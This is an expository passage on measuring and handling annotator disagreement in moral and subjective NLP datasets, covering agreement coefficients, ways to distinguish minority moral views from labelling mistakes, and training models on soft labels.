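*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) presents a second dataset, which some of the same researchers later built from longer texts. It has 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums, covering US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Following a revision of the theory, annotators marked equality (equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit) instead of fairness. They could also mark "thin morality", a moral judgement that doesn't clearly refer to any foundation, and they stated how confident they were.

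As on Twitter, most kappas were low but became medium to high after adjustment for how rare the labels were. Labels were even rarer here. With ties again counted as majorities, only 323 comments expressed purity, about 2% of the total. Nine of those were in the nostalgia forum, so a kappa for purity there depends on very few comments.

Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose five to label the rest of the dataset, partly for their commitment and partly for how reliably their labels matched other people's. This makes sense if an unusual label is usually a mistake. But if some of the other 22 disagreed because they had a different view of morality, the selection removed that view before the main labelling began. Like Hoover and colleagues, Trager and colleagues warned that chasing agreement can suppress natural variation. They encouraged annotators not to ignore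 their own beliefs to match others, although choosing annotators partly for their agreement worked against that advice.

Annotators for both corpora labelled what a text expresses, whereas those for Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of short rules of thumb about social behaviour, judged the rules themselves. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* uses a subset of these rules with 100 annotators, 50 for each rule, who chose among five answers. Fifty answers make it possible to estimate how opinion divides on a single rule. If half the public would choose a given answer, the share who choose it in a random sample of 50 will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 29 points in a sample of three.

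The paper uses alpha in an unusual way, treating each demographic group as one annotator. A high value therefore means that the groups' typical answers match, even if individuals disagree. For example, men and women could each be split in the same way and still have the same typical answer as groups.

Reddit users voted on who was in the wrong in each *Scruples* anecdote. The number of votes varies between anecdotes, so Krippendorff's alpha would suit them better than the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa. The voters also chose which anecdotes to judge, so a coefficient would measure agreement among people who wanted to comment on each story. *Scruples* also contains pairs of acts, and the five annotators who compared each pair answered the question they were given instead of choosing it.

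### Who benefits and what should be done

A more controlled comparison comes from *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), a paper mainly about fairness in language models. Three annotators answered several questions about each of 100 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students and must decide whether to report it. Annotators said which option was better for the friend, leaving aside what was right. They also said which option the teacher should take, once from the dilemma alone and once after reading a bad consequence of each option.

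| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Average agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described? | 0.92 | 96% |
| Does the description of the person use good, bad or neutral words? | 0.71 | 86% |
| Which option should be taken, from the dilemma alone? | 0.32 | 66% |
| Which option should be taken, after reading the consequences? | 0.36 | 68% |

For questions with two possible answers, we can also use the pairwise figures to work out how often all three annotators agreed. They all agreed about who benefits on 94 dilemmas, but about what to do on only 49 before reading the consequences and 52 afterwards. If each had answered by tossing a coin, all three would have agreed on about 25.

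Rarity can't explain this contrast, because the figures imply chance agreement of about one half for all three questions. General carelessness can't explain it either, since people who weren't reading the dilemmas would not have agreed 96% of the time about who benefits. The annotators understood the situations well enough to see whose interests were at stake but still reached different decisions. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the disagreement to moral ambiguity in the dilemmas.

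A moral decision requires people to weigh considerations against each other, and two annotators can accept the same facts and weigh them differently. The teacher's friend is clearly better off if nobody reports the bullying, but annotators can still disagree about whether the friendship should count for anything against the students' welfare. The gap may also arise because annotators filled in missing details differently, such as how serious the bullying was or whether a private word might stop it.

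The small rise in kappa from 0.32 to 0.36 is weak evidence that reading the consequences increased agreement. Annotators were unanimous on three more dilemmas, and with only 100 dilemmas, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13. The same people answered both times, so some may have stuck with their first choice. The first condition also relied on annotators following an instruction not to read the consequences, which their spreadsheet displayed next to the dilemma.

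Having only three annotators limits the study more severely, because very different populations could have produced its results. Suppose every dilemma divides the public 78 to 22. Three randomly chosen people would then agree unanimously about 49% of the time. Now suppose everyone agrees on 32% of the dilemmas and the public is split in half on the rest. The unanimity rate would again be about 49%, and the average agreement between pairs (66%) and the kappa would also be the same. Adding thousands more dilemmas would not help, because with three annotators and two options both populations produce the same mixture of unanimous answers and two-to-one splits. With five annotators, the results would begin to differ, as fewer than 30% of dilemmas would split three to two in the first population and more than 40% in the second.

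Three people are also too few to show which groups disagree, but the pairwise figures show that no single annotator was the regular dissenter. When they decided from the dilemma alone, they split on 51 dilemmas, and the three were outvoted 19, 16 and 16 times. This differs from the suppression argument, in which the same people are outvoted repeatedly. An annotator could still be consistently outvoted on one kind of dilemma, such as those about loyalty to friends, without these totals showing it.

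### Are factual questions easier to agree on?

*That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "cancelling", the public shunning of people over something they said or did, found a gap in the same direction. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the samples that annotators labelled, was 0.501 for stance (the attitude a text expresses) and 0.222 for acceptability. Stance is the more factual question, but agreement on it was still far below the 0.92 that Shafiei and colleagues found for who benefits. The studies used different texts, people and coefficients, so comparing questions within each study is safer than comparing them across studies.

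The foundation labels suggest that people disagree about more than verdicts. Annotators of the Twitter corpus described what a tweet expressed, not whether they approved of it, yet their kappas were mostly no higher than the 0.32 for decisions about dilemmas. Álvarez and Araque quote a tweet that presents Hurricane Sandy as God's response to people who ignore climate change. Annotators labelled it as authority, purity and fairness. Álvarez and Araque suggest that the religious content explains the first two labels, and that someone chose fairness because they saw the storm as divine justice. All three labels are defensible, and people could choose different ones even if they agreed completely about God, hurricanes and the climate.

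Álvarez and Araque also trained classifiers to recognise tweets on which annotators disagreed. On samples with roughly equal numbers of tweets with and without disagreement, accuracy ranged from 48% on the hate speech topic, which is no better than guessing, to 79% on the Baltimore protests. Words such as "evil", "god", "duty" and "racism" pushed the prediction towards disagreement, and words such as "photo" and "internet" pushed it towards agreement. They conclude that strongly moral texts are harder to label. The labelling task itself probably explains part of this, because a tweet about a photo gives annotators little reason to choose anything but "non-moral", while a tweet about God and duty could fit several foundations.

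### Why a low coefficient doesn't identify the cause

The two annotators who each marked purity in 9% of tweets differed on ten tweets in every hundred. Those ten could all be about sex, with one annotator counting casual sex as impure and the other counting only blasphemy. They could be vague tweets that either annotator might label differently the next day. Or the differences could be mistakes made out of boredom. The counts and the kappa of 0.39 would be the same in each case.

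Researchers sometimes attribute low agreement to causes that the scores alone can't establish. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which also applies moral foundations theory, to posts on a Chinese social network, reports high kappas for about half of its topics. It attributes the lower ones to ambiguity in the posts and subjective differences between annotators. Both explanations are plausible, but the kappas can't show how much each contributed. Ren and colleagues likewise treat low alpha as evidence of subjectivity, although alpha would also be low if the annotators had misunderstood the guide to the foundations. Separating these causes requires other evidence, such as whether annotators repeat their labels or can give reasons for them. It also helps to ask an easier question about the same items, such as the question about who benefits in the dilemma study.

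### The trouble with thresholds

Many researchers judge a dataset by whether its kappa passes a fixed threshold. On one common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". Researchers use even these names inconsistently. *That is Unacceptable* calls 0.222 fair, while Shafiei and colleagues call 0.32 and 0.36 moderate.

An agreement cut-off makes some sense when the question has a clear answer. If annotators had reached an agreement of only 0.32 on who benefits from an option, the instructions or the annotators would probably have been at fault, and the researchers would have been right to stop and fix the problem. On the decision question, the same value may accurately measure how divided people are.

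Using a fixed threshold also treats rare and common labels as comparable. The imaginary annotators who notice 80% of relevant tweets would pass a threshold of 0.4 for a common concern and fail it for a rare one. A researcher who dropped every label below the threshold would tend to drop purity first. Using the adjusted kappa on the same labels would reverse the result.

The larger danger is that the steps people take to reach the threshold can each remove minority views on a moral question. Besides tightening the guidelines, people can raise kappa by replacing annotators who disagree, discarding contested items or recruiting people who think alike. A high kappa from thirteen like-minded students may reflect how the researchers recruited them more than how clear the moral content was.

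## Collecting labels so that a moral view can be told from a mistake

Researchers can rarely go back and ask annotators why they disagreed once the labelling is over. If they want to keep moral disagreement but not mistakes, they have to collect evidence for telling them apart when they collect the labels.

### Text, task and annotator

Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the text, the task or the annotator. Annotators may disagree because a text is ambiguous or lacks context. "She got what was coming to her" could be gloating over an assault or praise for a hard-earned promotion, and people with identical morals will judge it differently if they imagine different events. Annotators may also disagree because the task asks a vague question. "Is this post offensive?" doesn't specify who might be offended, so one annotator may answer for herself while another guesses what most readers would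 think. Annotators also differ in values and experience, and some answer carelessly.

Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation from random variation. A model can learn only the systematic kind, because it recurs under the same conditions. In moral labels, each of the three sources can produce both kinds.

| Source | Moral example | Systematic or random |
|---|---|---|
| Text: ambiguity | Readers imagine different events behind "She got what was coming to her" | Systematic if people's backgrounds steer their reading, otherwise random |
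| Task: vague question | Some annotators answer for themselves, others for the public | Systematic if each annotator sticks to one reading |
| Task: fatigue | A mild insult seems harmless after fifty violent threats | Mostly random if the order of items varies |
| Annotator: values | One annotator always condemns mockery of the dead | Systematic |
| Annotator: misunderstanding | One annotator judges the user's question instead of the chatbot's reply | Systematic |
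| Annotator: inattention | One annotator presses the wrong button | Random |

A label doesn't necessarily express a moral view just because a model can predict it, since a misunderstanding can be as systematic as a moral value. Oesterling and colleagues found that some annotators judged the user instead of the chatbot, and a model could learn to imitate them.

Random variation limits what researchers gain by recording who gave each label. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) studied a non-moral task, identifying the unstated link between two sentences, such as cause or contrast. A model given each annotator's identity correctly predicted 84% of individual labels with five categories but only 44% with 17. They attribute part of the difficulty to annotators' inconsistent answers in demanding cases.

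### Asking for a view or imposing a standard

Before collecting labels, researchers need to decide whether they want annotators' own judgements. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call guidelines descriptive if they invite annotators to apply their own beliefs, and prescriptive if they tell annotators to apply one specified belief. A sociologist studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a filter to enforce its rules needs prescriptive ones.

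To test the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Supporting material | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
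| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The wording of the question made little difference by itself. People who received only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinion, and the same tweets tended to cause disagreement in both groups. Detailed rules produced the high agreement, but that agreement doesn't show that the rules were morally right or that anyone changed their mind, since a person can apply a rule accurately while thinking it foolish.

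The choice of guidelines also determines what counts as a mistake. Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means the researchers have something to fix, either a misapplied rule or a gap in the rules. Under descriptive guidelines, an annotator errs only by giving a label that doesn't express their own judgement, for example through a slip or a misreading, and nobody can tell this from the label alone. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice of guidelines open, because the resulting labels neither reflect people's beliefs clearly nor follow one standard consistently.

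Prescriptive guidelines make the chosen standard public, so outsiders can read and contest it. But someone has to choose that standard, and the people it affects may have no part in the choice. Annotators also still need some personal judgement, because no set of rules covers every post. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item as well as the label. If two annotators disagree about a post and cite different rules, the researchers can check whether the rules overlap. If they cite the same rule, its wording may be unclear or one of them may have misapplied it.

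Vague instructions create disagreement that researchers did not intend to study. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which more than half wanted more context for confusing tasks, and over two-thirds thought knowing the purpose of the labelling would help. But telling annotators the purpose can change their answers, so researchers should give everyone the same explanation and publish it with the labels.

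### How many people it takes to hear a minority view

No guideline can bring out a view that nobody among the annotators holds. If a share s of the population holds a view and researchers choose n annotators at random for each item, the chance that at least one of them holds it is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For a view held by 10% of people, five annotators give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Raising the chance to 95% takes 29 annotators.

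| Share of people who hold the view | Chance that it appears among 5 annotators | Annotators needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 |

A single dissenting label could also be a slip, so it helps to have at least two people who hold a minority view label the same item. If 10% of people hold the view, researchers need 46 annotators for a 95% chance of this. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. They mention a study of toxic language that recruited 641 people but could ask them about only 15 texts.

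Having many annotators label each item isn't enough to tell a minority view from a mistake. Suppose that 10% of annotators hold a minority view and that everyone mistakenly gives the answer opposite to their own view 15% of the time. (At that rate, people would contradict themselves on about a quarter of repeated items.) Dissenting labels then make up 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 22% of the total, and only 39% of these come from people who hold the minority view. Adding annotators to each item doesn't change this proportion. Collecting more labels from each annotator does help, because over ten similar items, someone with the minority view will dissent eight or nine times on average, and someone with the majority view once or twice.

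These calculations assume a random sample from the population of interest, which researchers have to define. Röttger and colleagues cite a project on harassment of women journalists that asked women journalists to do the labelling. A random sample of the public would have contained almost none of them. Fleisig and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing projects often don't limit how much one person can label, so a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset that lists hundreds of annotators.

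### Overlap, identifiers and privacy

To find out whether the same person keeps dissenting, researchers need a stable identifier and enough labels for each annotator. To compare two annotators directly, they also need items that both have labelled. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe four datasets they released for a competition on learning from disagreement. All four identify annotators by code, but they differ greatly in how many items annotators share. In one, the same four people labelled all 500 items. In another, on sarcasm, 872 people gave 31,984 ratings of 7,036 short exchanges, or about 37 each. If the researchers had assigned the exchanges at random, two typical annotators would have shared fewer than one on average.

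A compromise is to give every annotator the same small set of items and divide the rest among them. The shared items show how annotators differ, and the rest cover more content. For moral labels, the shared set should include several items on the same issue, such as insults to religious figures, because one dissent on each of ten unrelated issues is hard to interpret.

Background information such as age, religion or politics can help researchers check whom they recruited, whether or not it helps predict labels, but it also makes annotators easier to identify. The four people who labelled the 500 items were master's students in computational linguistics and the first author of the paper that introduced the dataset. The competition's data lists their gender, age, nationality and education, so a colleague could probably identify each of them. This does little harm, because they were judging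 whether one sentence followed from another. A list of their verdicts on abortion or blasphemy would be far more sensitive.

The competition's organisers put the background data in a separate file. This makes the data easier to withhold, but separating the files protects nobody if both are public and share the same codes. Researchers can record broad age bands instead of exact ages, leave out details they don't plan to use, or release sensitive files only to people who sign an agreement. Fleisig and colleagues add that repeatedly asking members of a minority to label abuse of their own group burdens them, especially if the finished system does little for them.

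### Asking the same person twice

The most direct check for random answers is to ask annotators the same question again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found in *Consistency is Key* that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported doing this. In their own experiment, 16 American crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then did so again two weeks later. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly. The tweets for the offensiveness task came from the same dataset as the tweet about Democrats.

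| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement of one person with themselves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 points |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 points |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 points |
| Does the expression refer to anything? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |

Overall, people gave a different answer the second time on about 26% of items. Suppose annotator i calls a tweet offensive with probability pᵢ each time they see it. They contradict themselves with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and disagree with annotator j with probability pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) + pⱼ(1 − pᵢ). Subtracting the average of the two annotators' self-contradiction rates from their rate of disagreement leaves (pᵢ − pⱼ)², so the gap column measures stable differences between people. It would be zero if everyone had the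 same tendencies.

For offensive tweets, annotators disagreed with each other on 31.7% of tweets and with themselves on 25.6%. This gap of 0.061 means that two annotators' probabilities typically differed by about 0.25, which is a real difference. But about four-fifths of the disagreement would have remained if everyone had shared the same tendencies. This counts against the perspectivist practice of treating each dissenting label as someone's considered position. The tweets were unusually contentious and there were only 16 annotators, so the proportion could be quite different in an ordinary dataset.

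The study also found that stable differences were largest for judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, which many researchers regard as an objective matter. This undermines the idea that only social questions are subjective.

Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to sort items. An item would be subjective if people contradicted each other but not themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they did both. To test this, two researchers classed each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classes were not significantly related to the agreement rates (p = 0.26). But the two researchers barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.26 for the offensive tweets, so the test may have failed because their classes were unreliable rather than because the idea was wrong. Either way, agreement rates alone are not yet enough to show that a particular post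 divides people morally.

An earlier experiment on hate speech shows how much individuals vary in how consistently they label. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, analysed 22 speakers of German and English who had correctly labelled every control item (a clear-cut example of hateful language used to catch inattention). After at least two weeks, they repeated their own answers 74.5% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. With two possible answers, random labelling would give about 50%. Someone who reverses four answers in five has more likely confused the response options than changed their moral views. The whole group's majority label stayed the same on 88.4% of items.

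Repeating a question catches slips, but an annotator who misunderstood the instructions the first time will probably misunderstand them again. Inconsistent answers can also be sincere, since someone who finds a case finely balanced may lean one way in March and the other in April. A dataset could represent that person better with a probability than with either label.

### Asking for reasons

An annotator can misunderstand a question yet answer consistently, and the reason they give can reveal the misunderstanding. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a two-round procedure for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Although this isn't a moral task, the procedure would also apply to moral judgements.

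Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 items and write one sentence to justify each label. Annotators could give an item several labels, and they produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it to an item still accepts their own explanation for it.

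When annotators checked their own explanations, they stood by 89% of them. Counting each label once per item, there were 878 labels before this check and 749 after it, so 129 labels (15%) were errors by the researchers' definition. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Some variation remained, with an average of 1.5 accepted labels per item.

For example, annotators read a text saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and had to decide whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents, not dollars. In the second round, two colleagues found this explanation sensible, but the annotator who wrote it rejected it, so the label counts as an error under the definition. The text gives no maximum price, so the annotator was probably right to withdraw the explanation.

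The researchers could instead have let the other annotators decide which labels to keep. When they kept only labels whose explanations at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha rose to 0.69 and 642 labels remained. This rule would be dangerous for moral labels because it brings back the majority vote, this time to decide which reasons count. An annotator who objected to a joke on religious grounds would lose the label if the other three were secular and found the objection senseless. Letting people withdraw only their own labels avoids this, but it keeps any mistake that the annotator who made it doesn't notice.

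Explanations also reveal disagreement behind identical labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, annotators who chose the same label had understood the text differently. Two people could both condemn the teacher who doesn't report a bullying colleague, one because students were harmed and the other because the teacher broke a school rule. They would probably disagree if the rule changed. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who used the same type of reasoning were highly likely to choose the same label. This is less certain to hold for moral questions, since people can name the same considerations and weigh them differently.

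The second round also provides more data for statistical analysis. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these data to estimate each item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators. However, each person spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of paid work per item. On a large moral dataset, researchers would probably have to limit explanations to contested items and a random sample of the others. They would need the sample to find cases where people agreed for different reasons.

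### Comparing newcomers with experts

In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to search German texts for "moralizations", which are arguments that use moral values to support a demand. "Immigrants are taking jobs from hardworking citizens and undermining our values" counts because it implies a demand to restrict immigration. A neutral report on research into child poverty does not count, even though it mentions a moral issue.

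Five people judged 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. Two were student assistants with a few months on the project, and three were experts with more than a year. The students marked 23–24% of the passages as moralizations, while the experts averaged 38%. The experts also agreed with each other more than the students did. Becker and colleagues conclude that people's everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than the project's definition, and that experience with the definition broadens what they notice.

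On this reading, many of the missing labels were mistakes, because the guidelines were prescriptive and the students didn't apply them fully. These omissions don't show that the students had different morals or would have approved of the passages they left unmarked. But the comparison is imperfect because the experts belonged to the project that wrote the definition, and people who work together for a year may develop shared habits that aren't in the written instructions. If a newcomer can't reproduce the experts' labels from the instructions, the instructions may need correcting.

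If the question had been descriptive (does this passage sound moralizing to you?), the students' answers would have been good data about how people use the word, and replacing them with the experts' labels would have introduced an error. Expertise helps most when there is a rule or a body of knowledge to apply. That knowledge can come from experience, such as familiarity with how a community uses its own slang.

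### How other people's verdicts change a label

Checks that involve other annotators can alter the views they are supposed to measure. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 135 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of the 2,159 participants read two dilemmas, gave a verdict on each and rated their confidence in it. They then saw a summary of how Reddit users had judged the case and answered again. The summaries contained no arguments, only how many users agreed and disagreed with the participant, how certain each side sounded, or both. A control group sorted the dilemmas by topic instead of seeing a summary.

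| What participants saw | Weakened: changed verdict or became less confident | Strengthened: same verdict, more confident |
|---|---|---|
| No social information | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty of each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Division of verdicts | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

(The last column leaves out people who were already fully confident.)

Just seeing how the verdicts were split tripled the rate at which participants weakened their judgements, and they were more likely to do so the more users disagreed with them. Showing annotators a running vote would therefore tend to weaken minority labels before anyone aggregated them. When participants saw both kinds of information, those whose own side sounded certain weakened their judgements less often, while the other side's certainty had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues note that certainty on one's own side can help a minority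 resist pressure but can also protect a mistaken judgement from correction.

Annotators should answer alone first, and researchers should keep that answer even if they later invite a revision. The finding also makes the results of the two-round procedure harder to interpret, because annotators judged their own explanations while looking at everyone else's. Some may have withdrawn a label because they noticed a mistake, and others because nobody had agreed with them. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking annotators to review their own explanations alone before showing them anyone else's. The same worry applies to votes on Reddit, since users may read other people's comments before giving a verdict.

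The rate of change in the control group may be low because people answered twice within one session, when they could easily remember what they had said. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most of the papers that reported repeat labels had also collected them within a single session, which probably made annotators look more consistent than they were.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Most projects can't afford to have 29 people label every item. Van der Meer and colleagues (2024) propose annotator-centred active learning. In ordinary active learning, a model trained on the labels so far helps choose the next item to label, often one it classifies with low confidence. The annotator-centred version also selects who labels the item, and aims to cover the range of views at lower cost. For example, if several secular annotators have already judged a joke about a saint, a religious annotator's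 label will probably add more than another secular annotator's.

If the procedure seeks out likely dissenters, their share of the labels will be larger than their share of the population, so the resulting soft labels will overstate how common the minority view is. Researchers can correct for this if they record how likely each annotator was to be asked, or they can estimate proportions from a separate sample labelled by randomly chosen annotators.

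Golazizian and colleagues (2024) use few-shot annotator adaptation to reduce the number of labels needed from each additional person. A small group labels many items, and a model learns from their labels. Each new annotator then labels only a few items, which the model uses to adapt to that person. For example, representing 30 people's judgements of 1,000 posts takes 30,000 labels if everyone labels every post. If five people label all the posts and the other 25 label 60 each, it takes 6,500.

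The remaining 23,500 judgements are then predictions, and researchers should store them separately from what people said. The predictions will probably be worst for newcomers whose views are unlike those of anyone in the original five. Mistakes also do more damage when there are only 60 labels to learn from, so some of those 60 should be repeats, even though this leaves fewer for new content.

### What to do with annotator D's label

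Annotator D and one other person marked the tweet about Democrats terrorizing "old folks" as not offensive. The real dataset doesn't show why, but suppose the researchers had asked for D's personal opinion and could contact D again.

They would start with control items. D marks obvious threats as offensive and harmless remarks about the weather as not offensive, so D isn't giving every item the same label. Two weeks later, D judges the tweet again along with nine others that insult politicians, and gives the same answer as before on nine of the ten, including this one. Someone who tossed a coin each time would repeat at least nine answers only about 1% of the time. Carelessness is therefore unlikely, but D could still have misread the tweet.

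So the researchers ask for a reason. If D writes, "I thought it was reporting a real attack", the label came from a misreading. Once D has read the tweet again, the researchers can mark the old label as withdrawn and add the new one. If D instead writes, "Parties have to put up with harsh language at election time", the label expresses a moral view about political speech, and the researchers should keep it even if the other four find the reason unconvincing.

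The researchers can also test D's stated reason by showing D the same tweet with "Republicans" in place of "Democrats". If D accepts that version too, the answer fits the stated principle. If D calls it offensive, party loyalty may explain the original label better than tolerance of harsh language. The label would still record D's judgement, but they should not cite it as evidence that D tolerates insults to political parties in general.

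The decision would be different if the researchers had asked D to apply a platform's rule against accusing political parties of terrorising people. "Not offensive" would then be an error, even if D sincerely believed the rule was too strict. To keep that opinion, the researchers could ask both whether each post breaks the rule and whether the annotator finds it offensive, and store the answers in separate columns.

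## Training on the share of annotators who chose each label

Developers who have kept every annotator's label can train on all of the labels by replacing the majority label with the soft label as the target in the loss function. The rest of the training procedure can stay the same.

### The loss for a three-to-two split

Write p꜀ for the share of annotators who chose label c, and q꜀ for the probability that the model gives to that label. The cross-entropy loss against the soft label is

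L = −Σ p꜀ log q꜀, summed over all the labels.

Three of five annotators called the tweet about Democrats offensive. With these shares as the target, the loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), where q is the model's probability for "offensive". With the majority label as the target, the loss is −log q.

| Model's probability for "offensive" | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
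|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.778 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The majority-label loss keeps falling as q rises to 1. The slope of the soft-label loss, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6, and the loss rises beyond that. Even a model that fits the soft label perfectly has a loss of 0.673 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), so a loss well above zero doesn't mean training failed.

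Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split the loss into two parts:

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the soft label, −Σ p꜀ log p꜀. It measures how evenly the annotators split and doesn't depend on the model. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p꜀ log(p꜀/q꜀), which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the annotators' shares. At q = 0.99, the loss of 1.848 consists of 0.673 from the annotators' disagreement and 1.175 from the model's overconfidence. Some researchers minimise the divergence instead of the cross-entropy, but the two differ only by the constant H(p), so training is the same.

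### Individual labels without names

If developers instead enter the tweet five times, as Cabitza and colleagues suggested, and the model doesn't know who gave which label, the five losses add up to

−3 log q − 2 log(1 − q) = 5 × [−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)]

This is five times the soft-label loss, so the best prediction is again 0.6. The multiplier matters only when items have different numbers of labels, since a tweet with ten labels then counts twice as much as a tweet with five.

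Developers can also draw one of each item's five labels at random in each epoch (one pass through the training set). Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the expected loss is again the soft-label loss. The training steps are noisier, because "offensive" pushes q up in some epochs and "not offensive" pushes it down in others. This extra noise is greatest for items on which annotators disagree most, and unanimous items have none.

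### Auxiliary tasks and other distances

An older approach keeps the single label as the main target and adds the soft label as a second one. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) gave a model two outputs, one for the reference label and one for the annotators' shares, and trained it on the sum of the two losses. The second output was there only to improve the first. Accuracy at tagging parts of speech rose from 85.7% to between 86.6% and 86.8%, depending on the loss. On a task about word stems, it rose from 73.6% to between 75.3% and 77.1%. These results show that annotator disagreement can help a model find a right answer. Neither task involves moral judgement, and both have accepted right answers, so the results do not show that a model trained this way can represent several views.

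Fornaciari and colleagues also tried the divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖p), for the second output. Both directions are zero when the model matches the soft label exactly, but as q approaches 1 for the tweet, KL(p‖q) grows without limit, while KL(q‖p) never exceeds 0.511. The reversed loss therefore penalises overconfidence less, which leaves a model freer to ignore a minority label when it can't fit every item. The reversed loss gave the best results in most of their experiments, although the differences between losses weren't significant.

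Other losses measure distance more directly. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues trained some models on measures from fuzzy set theory, which lets an item belong partly to several categories. With some distances, training on soft labels is no longer equivalent to training on individual labels. If the loss is the absolute difference between q and each annotator's label (1 for "offensive", 0 for "not offensive"), its average for the tweet is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q. This is lowest at q = 1, so training on all five individual labels would reproduce the majority's answer.

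### Moral foundations and human values

In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) ran the most direct test on moral content. They used the Twitter and Reddit corpora of moral foundations and about 9,000 arguments that 38 annotators had labelled for 20 human values. All three datasets record what a text expresses, not the annotator's own verdict.

They trained RoBERTa, a widely used text classifier, on majority labels and on soft labels. For the majority version, they averaged the probabilities of five separately trained models, which made a stronger baseline than a single model. The table shows the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares, measured as the amount of probability that would have to move from one answer to the other to make them equal. It also shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's true cases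 that the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that label. The last column is the average F1 for the fifth of annotators whose labels the model matched worst.

| Dataset | Training target | Distance from annotators' shares | F1 against majority labels | F1 for the worst-served fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Majority label | 0.119 | 0.828 | 0.540 |
| Twitter | Soft label | 0.117 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
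| Reddit | Majority label | 0.113 | 0.730 | 0.665 |
| Reddit | Soft label | 0.103 | 0.712 | 0.620 |
| Human values | Majority label | 0.134 | 0.639 | 0.519 |
| Human values | Soft label | 0.122 | 0.634 | 0.526 |

Training on soft labels brought the model's predictions closer to the annotators' shares on all three datasets, but only by about 9% on the Reddit and human values datasets and hardly at all on Twitter. By a second distance measure, the model trained on majority labels was closer on Twitter. Soft-label training also made the model's uncertainty follow the annotators' disagreement more closely, especially on Reddit, where the correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

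Training on the share of annotators who chose each label did little for the worst-served annotators. Their F1 scores barely changed on the Twitter and human values data and fell on Reddit, where the worst-served fifth is one person because the corpus has only five annotators. Large gains were unlikely anyway, because F1 requires a definite answer and each version of the model gave a single answer per item for all annotators.

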